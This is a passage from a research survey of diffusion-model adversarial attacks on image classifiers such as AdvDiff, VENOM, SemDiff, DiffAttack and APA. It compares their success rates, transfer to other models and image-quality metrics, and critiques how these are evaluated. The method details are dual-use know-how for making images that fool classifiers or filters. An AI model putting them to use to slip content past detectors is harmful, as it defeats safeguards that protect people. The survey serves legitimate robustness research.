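Dai and colleagues calculate AdvDiff's success rate by treating the class given to the generator as each image's true label. They warn that this label can be wrong. An attack meant to make the classifier mistake a mushroom for something else may generate an image of that other thing, and the classifier's correct answer then counts as a success. To look for such failures, they measure precision (how realistic the generated images are) and recall (how much of the variety of real images they cover). Attacking through a GAN lowered precision from 0.95 to 0.81 and raised recall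 from 0.21 to 0.35, which they interpret as a sign of poor images and flipped labels. The changes with AdvDiff were smaller, with precision falling from 0.94 to 0.90 and recall rising from 0.73 to 0.75. These figures describe a whole set of images, so they can't establish what any one image shows.

With full access to ResNet-50, AdvDiff succeeded on 99.8% of images, taking about nine seconds per image. The same images fooled ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and ViT-B only 15% to 21% of the time. An untargeted version reached 36% to 52%, but its FID was worse (22.8 versus 16.2).

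### VENOM

*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion with a text prompt. After each denoising step, it adds the classifier's gradient, averaged with earlier gradients. It switches this guidance off as soon as the partly denoised image fools the classifier, and back on if later denoising undoes the attack. Averaging and switching together lowered the FID from 36.1 to 14.5, and switching accounted for most of the improvement.

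Each image's true label comes from its prompt, which can be ambiguous. For example, "drake" may produce a duck or something quite different. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues generated images for ImageNet's 1,000 class names and kept the 466 classes whose images ResNet-50 recognized. Even then, ResNet-50 correctly labelled only 72% of unattacked images from those 466 classes, compared with 40% from all 1,000.

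The filter relies on ResNet-50, which is also the classifier under attack. If ResNet-50 fails on a class because of a blind spot, the filter discards that class along with the ambiguous ones, even though an attack from noise is supposed to find such blind spots.

The VENOM paper compares its method with AdvDiff, AdvDiffuser and *SD-NAE*, which optimizes the embedding of the class name in the prompt. The table gives success rates in percent on 2,330 generated images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

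| Classifier | VENOM | AdvDiff | AdvDiffuser | SD-NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 99.2 | 98.8 | 31.4 | 55.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 50.4 | 60.7 | 41.1 | 57.3 |
| ViT | 35.0 | 42.5 | 33.1 | 50.9 |
| Mixer-B | 50.8 | 58.2 | 45.2 | 61.5 |

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues say the high transfer rates, which make SD-NAE look best, are misleading. They report that SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser produced invalid images in nearly half of cases, with distorted content or the wrong object. The table supports this, since both attacks have higher success rates on Inception-v3 and Mixer-B than on the ResNet-50 they were optimized against. That is odd for a transfer attack but expected if many images no longer show the intended class.

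Images that show the wrong object can greatly inflate an attack's measured success rate. If half of an attack's images show the wrong object, so that every good classifier rejects the intended label, and only a fifth of the valid images transfer, the measured success rate would be $0.5+0.5\times0.2=60\%$.

The comparison may be unfair to the older attacks, because Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues reimplemented AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser on Stable Diffusion. Their version of AdvDiffuser fooled ResNet-50 31.4% of the time, compared with 95.4% for Dai and colleagues' version in the AdvDiff paper.

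### SemDiff

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) think that changing noisy latents late in denoising produces superficial marks much like those of pixel attacks. *SemDiff* instead changes the deepest layer of the U-Net, where features correspond better to recognizable attributes.

For each attribute, such as "smiling", they train a small network to shift those features. CLIP checks that the picture changes in the direction of the words, and a second loss rewards the attacked classifier's mistakes. Then, for each new picture, the attack optimizes only the weights $w_{it}$ on the attributes:

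$$\min_{w}\;-\log f(y_a\mid\hat x_0)-\lambda_1\log g(y\mid\hat x_0)+\lambda_2\sum_i|w_{it}|.$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the current estimate of the clean picture, and $g$ is now a second classifier, VGG-16, which stands in for people as in the 2018 attack. Scoring the clean estimate instead of the noisy picture lets the attack work in the early steps. On faces, this raised the success rate from 65.7% to 100%.

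SemDiff, AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser each made 1,000 images per task from the same noise, with full access to the classifier. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, SemDiff succeeded 98.5% of the time and AdvDiff 99.1%, but SemDiff's FID was lower (29.6 versus 33.6). Its FID was the lowest in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks.

Some of the attributes make the true label doubtful. SemDiff can add cat fur, a short snout and pointed ears to make a classifier label a dog as a cat. VGG-16 recognizes real animal photographs with 99.8% accuracy, but that is little evidence of how well it labels a dog with a cat's ears. Giving VGG-16 more influence led to larger attribute changes and a higher FID, which suggests a conflict between fooling one classifier and satisfying the other. But changing only the smile made a gender classifier mislabel every face in one test, and a smile shouldn't change the gender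 people see. A vote like the one in 2018 would show how many of the animals people still see as dogs.

### How the two starting points differ

| | From a photograph | From noise |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the true label | The photograph's own label | The class or prompt given to the generator, or a human vote |
| Freedom of search | Pictures close to one original | Any picture of the class |
| Similarity measures | Distance from the photograph | Distance from an unattacked generated picture, or between sets of images |
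| Success | The classifier errs and the content survives | The classifier errs and people see the intended class |
| Main use | Getting a given picture past a classifier | Finding a classifier's blind spots |

An attacker who starts from random noise can draw new noise if an attempt fails. If one draw in ten gives a valid adversarial image, the chance of getting at least one in 20 independent draws is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Someone attacking a particular photograph can restart the optimization but can't swap the photograph for an easier one. Success rates per draw, per requested class and per photograph are therefore different quantities.

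Similarity scores aren't comparable between the two settings either. VENOM has an LPIPS of 0.058 when it starts from noise and 0.140 when it starts from photographs. The first figure compares two pictures from the same generator, while the second includes the losses from encoding and inverting a real image. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) also has to use a generated exemplar where no photograph exists. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation, assesses only altered images, not those generated from scratch.

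An adversarial image may not match its label, whether it starts from noise or from a photograph. An image generated from noise may be ambiguous from the start, or the attack may add the wrong object. *NatADiff* (2025) used weak guidance because stronger guidance sometimes put the adversarial class into the picture. An inverted photograph starts with a reliable label, but the image may change until the label no longer fits, as when the woman vanished from the sled. Such changes can be checked against the original photograph, which an image generated from noise doesn't have.

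### One attack from both starting points

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They ran VENOM and AdvDiff starting both from noise and from inverted photographs in the ImageNet-compatible dataset, always with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Classifier | VENOM: noise | VENOM: photograph | AdvDiff: noise | AdvDiff: photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
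| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 99.2 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 50.4 | 45.8 | 60.7 | 36.5 |
| ViT | 35.0 | 17.2 | 42.5 | 12.8 |
| Mixer-B | 50.8 | 36.0 | 58.2 | 29.2 |

VENOM and AdvDiff both appear to transfer better when they start from noise. But ResNet-50 mislabels 28% of the unattacked generated pictures, compared with about 7% of the photographs in DiffAttack's tests. That 21-point difference is larger than any of VENOM's gains, which range from 5 to 18 points. These gains may well have nothing to do with the attack, but confirming this would require the other classifiers' error rates on the unattacked generated pictures. AdvDiff gains 24 to 30 points, but Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found strong distortions in its generated images. They consider the results from photographs more reliable because those images stayed valid.

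Success also depends on whether the attack must produce a specific wrong label. When any wrong label counted, VENOM's success rate from photographs rose to 71.0% on Inception-v3 and 40.6% on ViT, well above its targeted results from noise. Comparing a targeted attack from noise with an untargeted one from a photograph would therefore confuse the effect of the starting point with the effect of targeting.

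The AdvDiff paper suggests the opposite, that generated images are harder to attack than photographs. Dai and colleagues ran DiffAttack on clean images from a class-conditional diffusion model, and it fooled ViT-B only 17.4% of the time. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues measured 50.4% on a ViT when the attack started from photographs. Class-conditional models can produce very typical examples of a class, which may be harder to make a classifier mislabel, whereas Stable Diffusion can produce widely varying images when prompted with only a class name. Differences in implementation could also contribute. In either case, the results depend heavily on the generator, so knowing only that an attack starts from noise is not enough to predict them.

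With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Huang and Tang report an average transfer rate of 49.7% for AdvDiff and 45.6% for DiffAttack. They note that AdvDiff doesn't use a reference image, and they leave it out of their comparison of image quality. These results therefore don't show whether the four-point difference comes from a better attack or from different pictures.

Starting from noise is most useful for finding where a classifier fails. A fixed test set has a limited number of images of any class, such as fire engines, but a generator can keep producing new ones. This also helps in fields such as medicine, where photographs are expensive to collect. Certificates for small pixel changes don't cover these failures, as the 2018 results showed. A low yield of valid images is tolerable for this purpose, as long as people check the ones that matter.

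Starting from a photograph makes more sense when the attacker needs a particular image, for example to get it past a filter. It also suits research on attacks, because every method can start from the same labelled pictures. To compare the two starting points fairly, researchers could have people label the generated pictures and the photographs, keep only those that every classifier gets right, and run the same untargeted attack on both sets. People would then need to label the results again.

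## Does the diffusion model make the images transfer better?

DiffAttack and LTA often fool transformers that ordinary pixel attacks do not, and researchers give different reasons. The manifold explanation is that changes that keep a picture natural affect features that all good classifiers use. Chen and colleagues add in the DiffAttack paper that their attack also has to fool the diffusion model, which serves as a second surrogate. Pan and colleagues and Shaar and colleagues attribute the transfer to coarse, low-frequency changes, which should depend less on one classifier's quirks. The attacks may also transfer better simply because they change the image more. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

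### DiffAttack without the diffusion model

Chen and colleagues tested the diffusion model's contribution by removing it. They attacked the pixels directly for the same 30 iterations, limiting changes to 16 colour levels, and compared this with DiffAttack without its cross-attention loss. Inception-v3 was the surrogate. The table gives the average remaining accuracy, in percent, and includes MI-FGSM from the same paper for comparison.

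| Target models | Pixel attack without diffusion | DiffAttack without the transfer loss | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, VGG-19, MobileNet-v2 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 37.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 88.3 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Four transformers | 86.6 | 74.2 | 76.6 |
| Two Mixers | 65.4 | 56.7 | 52.7 |
| All ten | 74.5 | 66.5 | 60.6 |
| FID | 69.2 | 61.6 | 80.5 |

The diffusion model lowers the overall average by eight points. It has the largest effect on the transformers and almost none on the three older convolutional networks, which are the targets most like Inception-v3. On four other classifiers with extra training against attacks, it lowers the average from 68.0% to 46.9%.

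But the pixel attack in this test is weak. MI-FGSM, the same kind of attack with momentum added, beats both versions. It beats the plain pixel attack by about 14 points, while the diffusion model's advantage is eight. DiffAttack's optimizer, AdamW, also uses a form of momentum by averaging successive gradients, so some of those eight points may come from the optimizer.

The test also removes the autoencoder, the denoising steps, the prompt and the self-attention loss at once. LTA transfers well with the autoencoder alone, so the denoising steps may not be responsible for the gain on transformers. Attacking the clean latent with DiffAttack's optimizer and number of iterations would show how much the denoising steps add.

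### Combinations of pixel attacks

Attackers usually combine several transfer techniques. Chen and colleagues started with S²I-FGSM and added momentum (MI), then random resizing and padding (DI), then gradient smoothing (TI), then averaging over dimmed copies of the image (SI). VGG-19 was the surrogate, and the accuracies are again in percent.

| Attack | Four convolutional networks | Four transformers | All ten targets | FID |
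|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²I-FGSM | 27.6 | 69.0 | 49.0 | 82.9 |
| with MI | 13.6 | 48.1 | 31.4 | 100.0 |
| with MI and DI | 9.9 | 41.4 | 26.2 | 104.5 |
| with MI, DI and TI | 14.0 | 42.0 | 27.9 | 104.9 |
| with MI, DI, TI and SI | 15.7 | 42.0 | 28.4 | 114.7 |
| DiffAttack | 28.3 | 47.7 | 38.2 | 63.9 |
| DiffAttack without structure controls | 21.8 | 31.2 | 25.5 | 96.2 |

Adding momentum and random resizing makes the pixel attack S²I-FGSM much stronger than standard DiffAttack, but also raises its FID. Chen and colleagues then removed DiffAttack's structure controls to bring the two FIDs closer together. With this change, the attacks are practically tied on average. S²I-FGSM leaves the convolutional networks with less than half the accuracy that DiffAttack does, while DiffAttack reduces the transformers' accuracy by ten points more than S²I-FGSM.

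The tied attacks have similar FIDs, but they may change each photograph by different amounts. When the images are made on ResNet-50, the recolouring attack NCF has a lower FID than S²I-FGSM (70.9 against 79.8) but more than twice its LPIPS (0.383 against 0.157). Without its structure controls, DiffAttack can rearrange the picture, so it may make much larger changes than the other attacks at a similar FID.

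At nearly equal LPIPS, which attack transfers better depends on the surrogate. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, DiffAttack (LPIPS 0.150) lowers accuracy by 10.8 points more than S²I-FGSM (0.155). With ConvNeXt, S²I-FGSM (0.159) lowers it by 1.7 points more than DiffAttack (0.154). This comparison uses S²I-FGSM without the momentum that helped it so much.

### The diffusion model as a second surrogate

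The evidence for the second-surrogate explanation was already weak, since the cross-attention loss improved transfer from Inception-v3 by only 1.1 points. Chen and colleagues compare this loss to an attack on CLIP, because both interfere with the match between an image and its category name. They tested the comparison by replacing the loss with an attack on CLIP, used as a classifier that picks the category name closest to the image. In other trials, they replaced the loss with an attack on a second ordinary classifier.

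The table gives the average remaining accuracy, in percent, on classifiers that the attacker didn't use.

| Surrogate models | DiffAttack | S²I-FGSM | FID: DiffAttack | FID: S²I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 38.2 | 49.0 | 63.9 | 82.9 |
| VGG-19 and CLIP | 37.3 | 41.4 | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| VGG-19 and Mixer-L | 34.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 83.9 |
| VGG-19 and Swin-B | 27.6 | 34.4 | 64.2 | 83.1 |
| VGG-19 and ResNet-50 | 27.1 | 38.0 | 62.1 | 84.7 |
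| ResNet-50 and ViT-B | 24.0 | 23.9 | 63.6 | 79.6 |

Replacing the cross-attention loss with CLIP barely changes DiffAttack's average result. The attack becomes stronger on transformers (ViT-B's accuracy falls from 52.9% to 46.1%) and weaker on convolutional networks (ResNet-50's rises from 21.1% to 27.2%). Adding CLIP improves S²I-FGSM by 7.6 points but slightly weakens PI-FGSM, so even a real second recognition model doesn't reliably help.

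Adding a second ImageNet classifier helps DiffAttack much more and barely changes its FID, so by that measure an attack can transfer better without visibly changing the images more. S²I-FGSM also benefits, and it matches DiffAttack when the surrogates are ResNet-50 and ViT-B. The diffusion model's advantage over a pixel attack may shrink when the surrogates include both a convolutional network and a transformer, although this was the only such pair without VGG-19.

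### Separating restoration from the attack

The loss on cross-attention maps also needs an object that the prompt can name. A deepfake detector classifies images as real or synthetic, and neither label names an object. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the diffusion model only to turn a latent back into an image. All the steps that make the image adversarial come after that, and an attacker can add standard transfer techniques to them.

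The method inverts an image through one or two steps of a 20-step schedule, using a caption from a vision-language model as the prompt. At each iteration it denoises and decodes the latent, applies random flips, crops, quarter turns or colour-channel removal to the resulting image, and sums the losses of several detectors. It adds a loss that penalizes distance from the original image, then updates the latent with MI-FGSM. The bound on the change starts at 0.05 and rises gradually to 0.3, so images that are easy to attack change less.

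Pei and colleagues used their diffusion attack to make images that fool one detector, a ResNet-50, and tested them on another, a DenseNet-121. Every attack succeeded, and the images had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.781 to the originals, where 1 means identical. A "traditional" pixel attack, which they don't name, succeeded 15.4% of the time at an SSIM of 0.788. Doubling the limit on its pixel changes raised its success rate to 43.4% but lowered its SSIM to 0.603. The diffusion attack also won a competition for attacks on deepfake detectors, scoring 2,740 against the runner-up's 2,709.

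These results show that a diffusion attack can transfer without using the diffusion model as a second surrogate. Pei and colleagues never remove the added techniques one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. They also don't test encoding and decoding alone as a control. Detectors rely on traces left by image generators, and a pass through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder might alter those traces without any attack.

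Jiang and colleagues measured how much two added techniques help their attack, APA. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the skip gradient, the basic version fooled unseen classifiers 48.3% of the time. Guiding the individual denoising steps with the surrogate's gradient raised this to 54.9%. Using what they call diffusion augmentation instead raised it to 62.4%, and using both raised it to 75.3%.

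Diffusion augmentation scores many variants of the image at each iteration. Each variant averages the final picture with a clean estimate from one of the last ten denoising steps:

$$x^{(t)}=r\!\left(\frac{D(\hat z_0^{(t)})+D(\bar z_0)}{2}\right).$$

Here $\hat z_0^{(t)}$ is the estimate at step $t$, $\bar z_0$ is the final latent, $D$ is the decoder and $r$ randomly pads, resizes and brightens the decoded image. The attack then averages the gradients. Chen and colleagues had suggested a similar method that creates the variants by random noising and denoising. Since $r$ is itself a standard transfer technique, the 14-point gain can't be attributed to the diffusion model alone. Testing a version with only $r$ would show how much of the gain comes from the diffusion model.

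### The manifold explanation

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) studied adversarial images on and off the manifold in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. For an image that a generator $g$ makes from input $z$, they searched for a small change $\zeta$ to the input:

$$\max_\zeta\;J(g(z+\zeta),y)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta.$$

The Adversarial Content Attack's search has the same form, apart from its penalty on distance. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary pixel attacks tend to leave the data manifold. Adversarial images also exist on the manifold, but they are essentially ordinary test errors and become rarer as a classifier generalizes better. Stutz and colleagues knew the true manifold for one of their datasets, which consisted of letters rendered from fonts.

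If on-manifold attacks find the ordinary errors that classifiers make on natural pictures, staying on the manifold helps transfer only to the extent that classifiers share those errors. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 10% of natural pictures. If their errors are unrelated, a picture that fools the first will fool the second only 10% of the time. If the second shares half of the first's errors, the rate is 50%.

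Classifiers trained on the same photographs probably share many errors, which would help explain why the Adversarial Content Attack succeeds about equally often across architectures. But natural-looking images don't always transfer well. The GAN-generated digits from the 2018 attack by Song, Kushman and colleagues transferred poorly even when people still recognized them. Adding pixel noise, which should move the digits off the manifold, improved transfer. Digits are much easier to classify than photographs, so classifiers' errors on them may have been too rare to overlap.

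Nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, so researchers can't check directly whether an attack has stayed on it. DiffAttack's targeted results are indirect evidence. Its targeted attacks succeeded on other classifiers 0.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance among 1,000 labels, so the attack doesn't seem to add features of the chosen class that those classifiers recognize. A higher learning rate raised the average to 3.7%, with 2.6% to 4.1% on the four transformers, where no pixel attack exceeded 0.3%. But it also distorted the images badly, so even this small success is poor evidence for the manifold explanation.

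### Coarse changes and large changes

The low-frequency explanation has mixed support. In the experiments on IDATA and LTA, making the changes coarser reduced transfer. When Shaar and colleagues widened LTA's blur from 0.3 to 1.2 latent positions, its average success rate fell from 97.8% to 82.3%. But blurring also makes the changes smaller, which could explain the drop.

Smoothing also affects pixel attacks unevenly. When Chen and colleagues added gradient smoothing to their combined attack, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 44.7% to 35.9%, but Swin-B's rose from 33.3% to 46.0%. Both models are transformers, so coarse changes evidently don't always help attacks transfer from convolutional networks to transformers.

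Changing the image more improves transfer within a single attack. Removing DiffAttack's controls, running LTA for more iterations and weakening the similarity penalty in a one-stage version of APA all make the attack stronger and the images less faithful. The size of the change explains much less of the difference in transfer between different attacks. The table gives results from Jiang and colleagues with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

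| Attack | LPIPS | Success on other models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| APA, prompt version | 0.09 | 62.1 |
| APA, exact gradient | 0.23 | 88.0 |
| APA, skip gradient | 0.25 | 75.3 |
| Diff-PGD with momentum | 0.29 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial Content Attack | 0.37 | 59.5 |
| Natural Color Fool | 0.40 | 41.9 |
| SAE | 0.43 | 36.4 |

The two colour attacks change the images most and transfer least. How an attack changes an image affects how well it transfers, although all the diffusion attacks here also differ in their transfer techniques.

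The comparison also depends on how the change to the image is measured. In Shaar and colleagues' tests, with images made against ResNet-50, DiffAttack fooled the other models 45.9% of the time and the pixel attack GI-FGSM 46.2%. DiffAttack changed the images less by LPIPS (0.124 against 0.323) but more by PSNR (23.3 against 25.9), which corresponds to a mean squared pixel error about 1.8 times as large. Similarly, LTA has a higher success rate than P2FA, a pixel attack that targets a classifier's internal features (88.7% against 81.3%), and almost the same LPIPS, but its squared error is about three times as large.

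### Why published scores disagree

Later papers often use DiffAttack and the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) as baselines. The table gives their average success rates, in percent, across each paper's own target models, excluding the surrogate.

| Paper introducing | DiffAttack from ResNet-50 | DiffAttack from Inception-v3 | ACA from ResNet-50 | ACA from Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack itself (2023) | 60.8 | 34.6 | 59.5 | – |
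| APA (2025) | – | – | 59.5 | – |
| ScoreAdv (2025) | 45.6 | – | – | – |
| IDATA (2026) | 60.9 | 34.6 | 60.5 | 36.7 |
| HAM (2026) | 60.4 | 34.5 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| LTA (2026) | 45.9 | – | – | – |

Some of the agreement between papers isn't independent confirmation. All ten DiffAttack success rates that Pan and colleagues give for ResNet-50 equal 100 minus the accuracies in the DiffAttack paper, so they probably come from that paper. The APA paper's average for the Adversarial Content Attack also matches the one in the attack's original paper, and the two papers share authors.

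Harder targets don't fully explain LTA's lower figure for DiffAttack, because the attack also did worse on the three models that appear in both papers. Its success in the LTA tests was 51.5% on MobileNet-v2, 47.0% on Inception-v3 and 29.4% on ViT-B, compared with 77.1%, 69.0% and 51.2% in the original paper. Shaar and colleagues used the recommended settings but a different sample of photographs and their own preprocessing. Resizing or cropping could weaken the attack, and their DiffAttack images also changed slightly less, with an LPIPS of 0.124 compared with 0.137. The VENOM paper reports 50.4% on a ViT, which is much closer to the original 51.2%.

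The papers disagree most about the Adversarial Content Attack from Inception-v3, which succeeds 36.7% of the time in the IDATA paper and 62.3% in the HAM paper. Its LPIPS is 0.390 in the first and more than 0.71 in the second, so the HAM test evidently changed the images far more. Resolution may be part of the reason, since the original program enlarges photographs to 512 by 512 pixels, while Pan and colleagues resize their test images to 224 by 224. But distortion can't fully explain the higher success rate, because from ResNet-50 a similar difference in LPIPS comes with only 3.4 points more success.

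The choice of surrogate has a large effect on transfer. In DiffAttack's original tests, the gap between its best and worst surrogates, ConvNeXt and Inception-v3, is wider than the gap between most competing attacks. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* states more generally that transfer depends on how well the surrogate and target align.

### A test at equal distortion

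A fair test would run every attack at several strengths on the same photographs and compare success rates for images that have been changed by the same amount. It would include at least three versions of one attack: one that changes the pixels, one that changes the clean latent and one that changes a partly inverted latent. All three would use the same optimizer, surrogates and random transformations. The difference in success rate between the first two would measure what the autoencoder contributes, and the difference between the last two would measure what denoising contributes.

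Researchers should match the attacks' distortion on each image, because two attacks can have the same average LPIPS even if one of them ruins a tenth of the photographs. They should also repeat the comparison with PSNR and human judgements, because LPIPS and squared error can rank the attacks differently. *SCOOTER* provides a procedure for collecting human judgements of images from DiffAttack and the Adversarial Content Attack.

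The autoencoder's reconstruction errors complicate the matching, since they alone use up nearly all of an LPIPS limit as small as DiffAttack's. A pixel attack on the original photograph can use the whole limit to fool the classifier. Starting all three versions from the autoencoder's reconstruction, and measuring distance from that reconstruction, would remove this disadvantage.

The IDATA paper's comparison of PI-FGSM and DiffAttack can't settle the question, because its LPIPS for PI-FGSM is doubtful. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the paper reports nearly equal LPIPS for the two attacks, 0.136 for PI-FGSM and 0.137 for DiffAttack, and success rates of 48.7% and 60.9%. Both it and the DiffAttack paper give PI-FGSM an FID of 97.9, but the DiffAttack paper gives it an LPIPS of 0.356. The two LPIPS values are unlikely to describe the same images.

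Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Expected result at equal distortion |
|---|---|
| The attack changes the image more | All three versions transfer equally well |
| Changes are low-frequency | A pixel attack limited to equally coarse changes catches up |
| The diffusion model is a second surrogate | The advantage depends on the cross-attention loss |
| Changes follow the manifold | The latent attacks keep their lead, even among images that people still label correctly |

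At DiffAttack's published speed, running its version at five strengths from four surrogates on 1,000 photographs would take about a week on one RTX 3090.

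## Is the content of the image kept?

Researchers who say that an attack keeps the content of a photograph may mean that the new image looks natural, that it resembles the original, that it shows the same object, or that people can't tell it was altered. An image can meet some of these standards and fail others. If an attack turns a fire engine into a convincing tow truck, the picture looks natural and nobody suspects an alteration, but it no longer shows the same object, so a classifier that labels it a tow truck is right. If an attack adds grain to the sky instead, the picture still shows the fire engine and stays close to the photograph, but viewers notice that something is wrong.

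An image is adversarial only if it still shows the original object, which is the claim that automatic scores measure least well.

| Claim | Measures that bear on it | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| The image looks natural | FID, NIMA and similar quality scores | Whether it shows what the photograph showed |
| It resembles the original | LPIPS, SSIM, PSNR | Whether the difference affects the label |
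| It shows the same object | Labels from people; CLIP similarity, weakly | How visible the changes are |
| It hides the alteration | People's guesses of "original" or "modified" | Whether the label still fits |

### Scores for natural appearance

In DiffAttack's tests, the unaltered photographs have an FID of 57.8 and the attacked images range from 62.3 to 73.3. Much of the 57.8 probably comes from the small sample. FID usually compares 2,048 features per image, including how they vary together, and 1,000 images are too few to estimate those relationships well. Very small differences in FID are not meaningful. For example, PerC-AL, an attack that makes faint colour changes, scores 57.7 with ConvNeXt as the surrogate, slightly better than the unaltered photographs.

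NIMA predicts how highly people would rate a photograph's appearance. Like similar scores, it uses only the picture being rated, not the original. The Adversarial Content Attack's images average 5.54, compared with 5.15 for the clean photographs, and they also do better on four other automatic scores. Reconstruction alone didn't raise NIMA, so the improvement comes from changing the noise.

The attack's designers suggest that these scores were learned from collections that include retouched photographs, and that the attack works like retouching. That is plausible, but it means the scores measure appeal rather than fidelity to the original, so a glossier picture of a different fire engine would also score well. The designers also show cases in which the attack changed the main subject, but they don't count how often this happens.

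### Distance from the original

LPIPS at least compares each adversarial image with the photograph it was made from. The table gives results from DiffAttack's tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. GAP is one of the GAN-based attacks.

| Attack | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 0.137 | 62.6 |
| GAP, separate perturbation for each image | 0.147 | 102.6 |
| S²I-FGSM | 0.157 | 79.8 |
| PI-FGSM | 0.356 | 97.9 |
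| Natural Color Fool | 0.383 | 70.9 |

DiffAttack has the best FID and LPIPS, but the two measures rank the other attacks differently. GAP has nearly the same LPIPS as DiffAttack but a much worse FID. Natural Color Fool has the second-best FID but the worst LPIPS, as expected from an attack that gives a scene new but believable colours.

*SCA* uses four measures of what it calls semantic consistency. One, the CLIP score, is the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the original and altered images. In the table, higher is better for every measure except LPIPS. cAdv is another recolouring attack.

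| Attack | CLIP score | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCA | 0.890 | 0.816 | 20.6 | 0.136 |
| cAdv | 0.840 | 0.992 | 20.0 | 0.270 |
| Natural Color Fool | 0.885 | 0.814 | 14.4 | 0.319 |
| ColorFool | 0.845 | 0.936 | 9.8 | 0.510 |
| Adversarial Content Attack | 0.744 | 0.514 | 11.0 | 0.597 |

SCA scores best on three of the four measures but falls well behind ColorFool on SSIM. SSIM mostly compares local patterns of light and dark, so an attack can recolour a picture drastically and still score well. ColorFool's PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about 83 levels out of 255 per colour value. The Adversarial Content Attack, which scored higher than the clean photographs on NIMA, comes last on SSIM, LPIPS and the CLIP score.

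The CLIP score comes closest to measuring whether the image still shows the same object, but it doesn't distinguish well between images. SCA beats Natural Color Fool, whose LPIPS is more than twice as high, by only 0.005. Pictures of two similar bird species could have very similar CLIP features but different correct labels. An adversarial image might also fool CLIP, since it is a neural network too, so a lower score doesn't prove that people see a different object.

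### Why reconstruction is the right control

An attacked image contains reconstruction errors as well as the attack's own changes. To separate them, researchers can run the same photograph through the same process, with the same prompt, guidance scale, number of steps and tuned embeddings, but without changing the latent. Any differences between this reconstruction and the attacked image come from the attack.

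The size of the reconstruction error varies a lot. In the tests of LTA, encoding and decoding alone gave an LPIPS of 0.118, about half of the complete attack's 0.235. An LPIPS of 0.13 in that setup could therefore come from an attack that changed almost nothing. Subtracting 0.118 from 0.235 doesn't give the attack's exact contribution, because LPIPS distances aren't additive.

The original photograph is still needed as a second control. Reconstruction alone can lose small lettering or distort a face, and if identifying the object depends on that detail, the label may be in doubt before the attack begins. *SCA* gives no scores for its unattacked reconstructions, so it is unclear how much of its 0.136 score comes from the attack.

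### Adversary Preferences Alignment

Jiang and colleagues treat visual consistency and attack success as conflicting preferences. If an attacker optimizes a weighted sum of the two, damaging the image is an easy way to raise the total. They call this reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Their attack, Adversary Preferences Alignment (APA), handles the two preferences in separate stages.

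The first stage teaches the diffusion model the photograph. Ideally, it would maximize the similarity between the photograph and the picture at the end of denoising, but then every update would need a full run of the sampler. Jiang and colleagues compare latents instead of pictures, and replace the comparison at the end with the error in the predicted noise at each step:

$$R_s(\Delta\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t,t,C)\big\|_2^2.$$

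This is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, and only the LoRA weights, $\Delta\theta$, change. Fine-tuning the whole network would be slower and could make it lose its ability to produce good images.

The second stage maximizes the surrogate's cross-entropy, $R_a=J(x',y)$, and has no term for similarity, so it relies on the fine-tuned network to keep the picture intact. In the main version, it changes the inverted noise using momentum and sign-based steps, as the Adversarial Content Attack does. Each value can move by up to 0.4, four times that attack's limit. Ten iterations of 0.04 can't exceed 0.4, so the bound has no effect.

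During the last ten denoising steps, the attack also adjusts the predicted noise:

$$\epsilon'_t=\epsilon_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\mathrm{sign}(m_t).$$

Here $m_t$ is a running total of normalized gradients from the surrogate. Instead of a half-denoised picture, the surrogate scores a blend of the photograph's latent $z_0$ and the current clean estimate $\hat z_0$:

$$z^{\text{in}}_t=\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z_0+\big(1-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\big)\,\hat z_0.$$

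The blend is 80% original photograph when the noise variance $1-\alpha_t$ is 0.64, and 20% when the variance has fallen to 0.04. The surrogate always receives a fairly clean picture, but at the noisier steps that picture is mostly the original photograph.

The table gives image scores with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The reconstruction uses the fine-tuned model without an attack.

| Images | SSIM | NIMA |
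|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 1.00 | 4.99 |
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 5.13 |
| APA, prompt version | 0.82 | 5.22 |
| APA, exact gradient | 0.69 | 5.39 |
| APA, skip gradient | 0.67 | 5.29 |
| Adversarial Content Attack | 0.61 | 5.38 |

Reconstructing the images without an attack accounts for about half of the exact version's loss in SSIM. The prompt version's SSIM is only 0.03 below that of the reconstruction, yet it fools unseen classifiers 62.1% of the time. Reconstruction alone raises the classifiers' error rate only from 6.8% to 7.6%.

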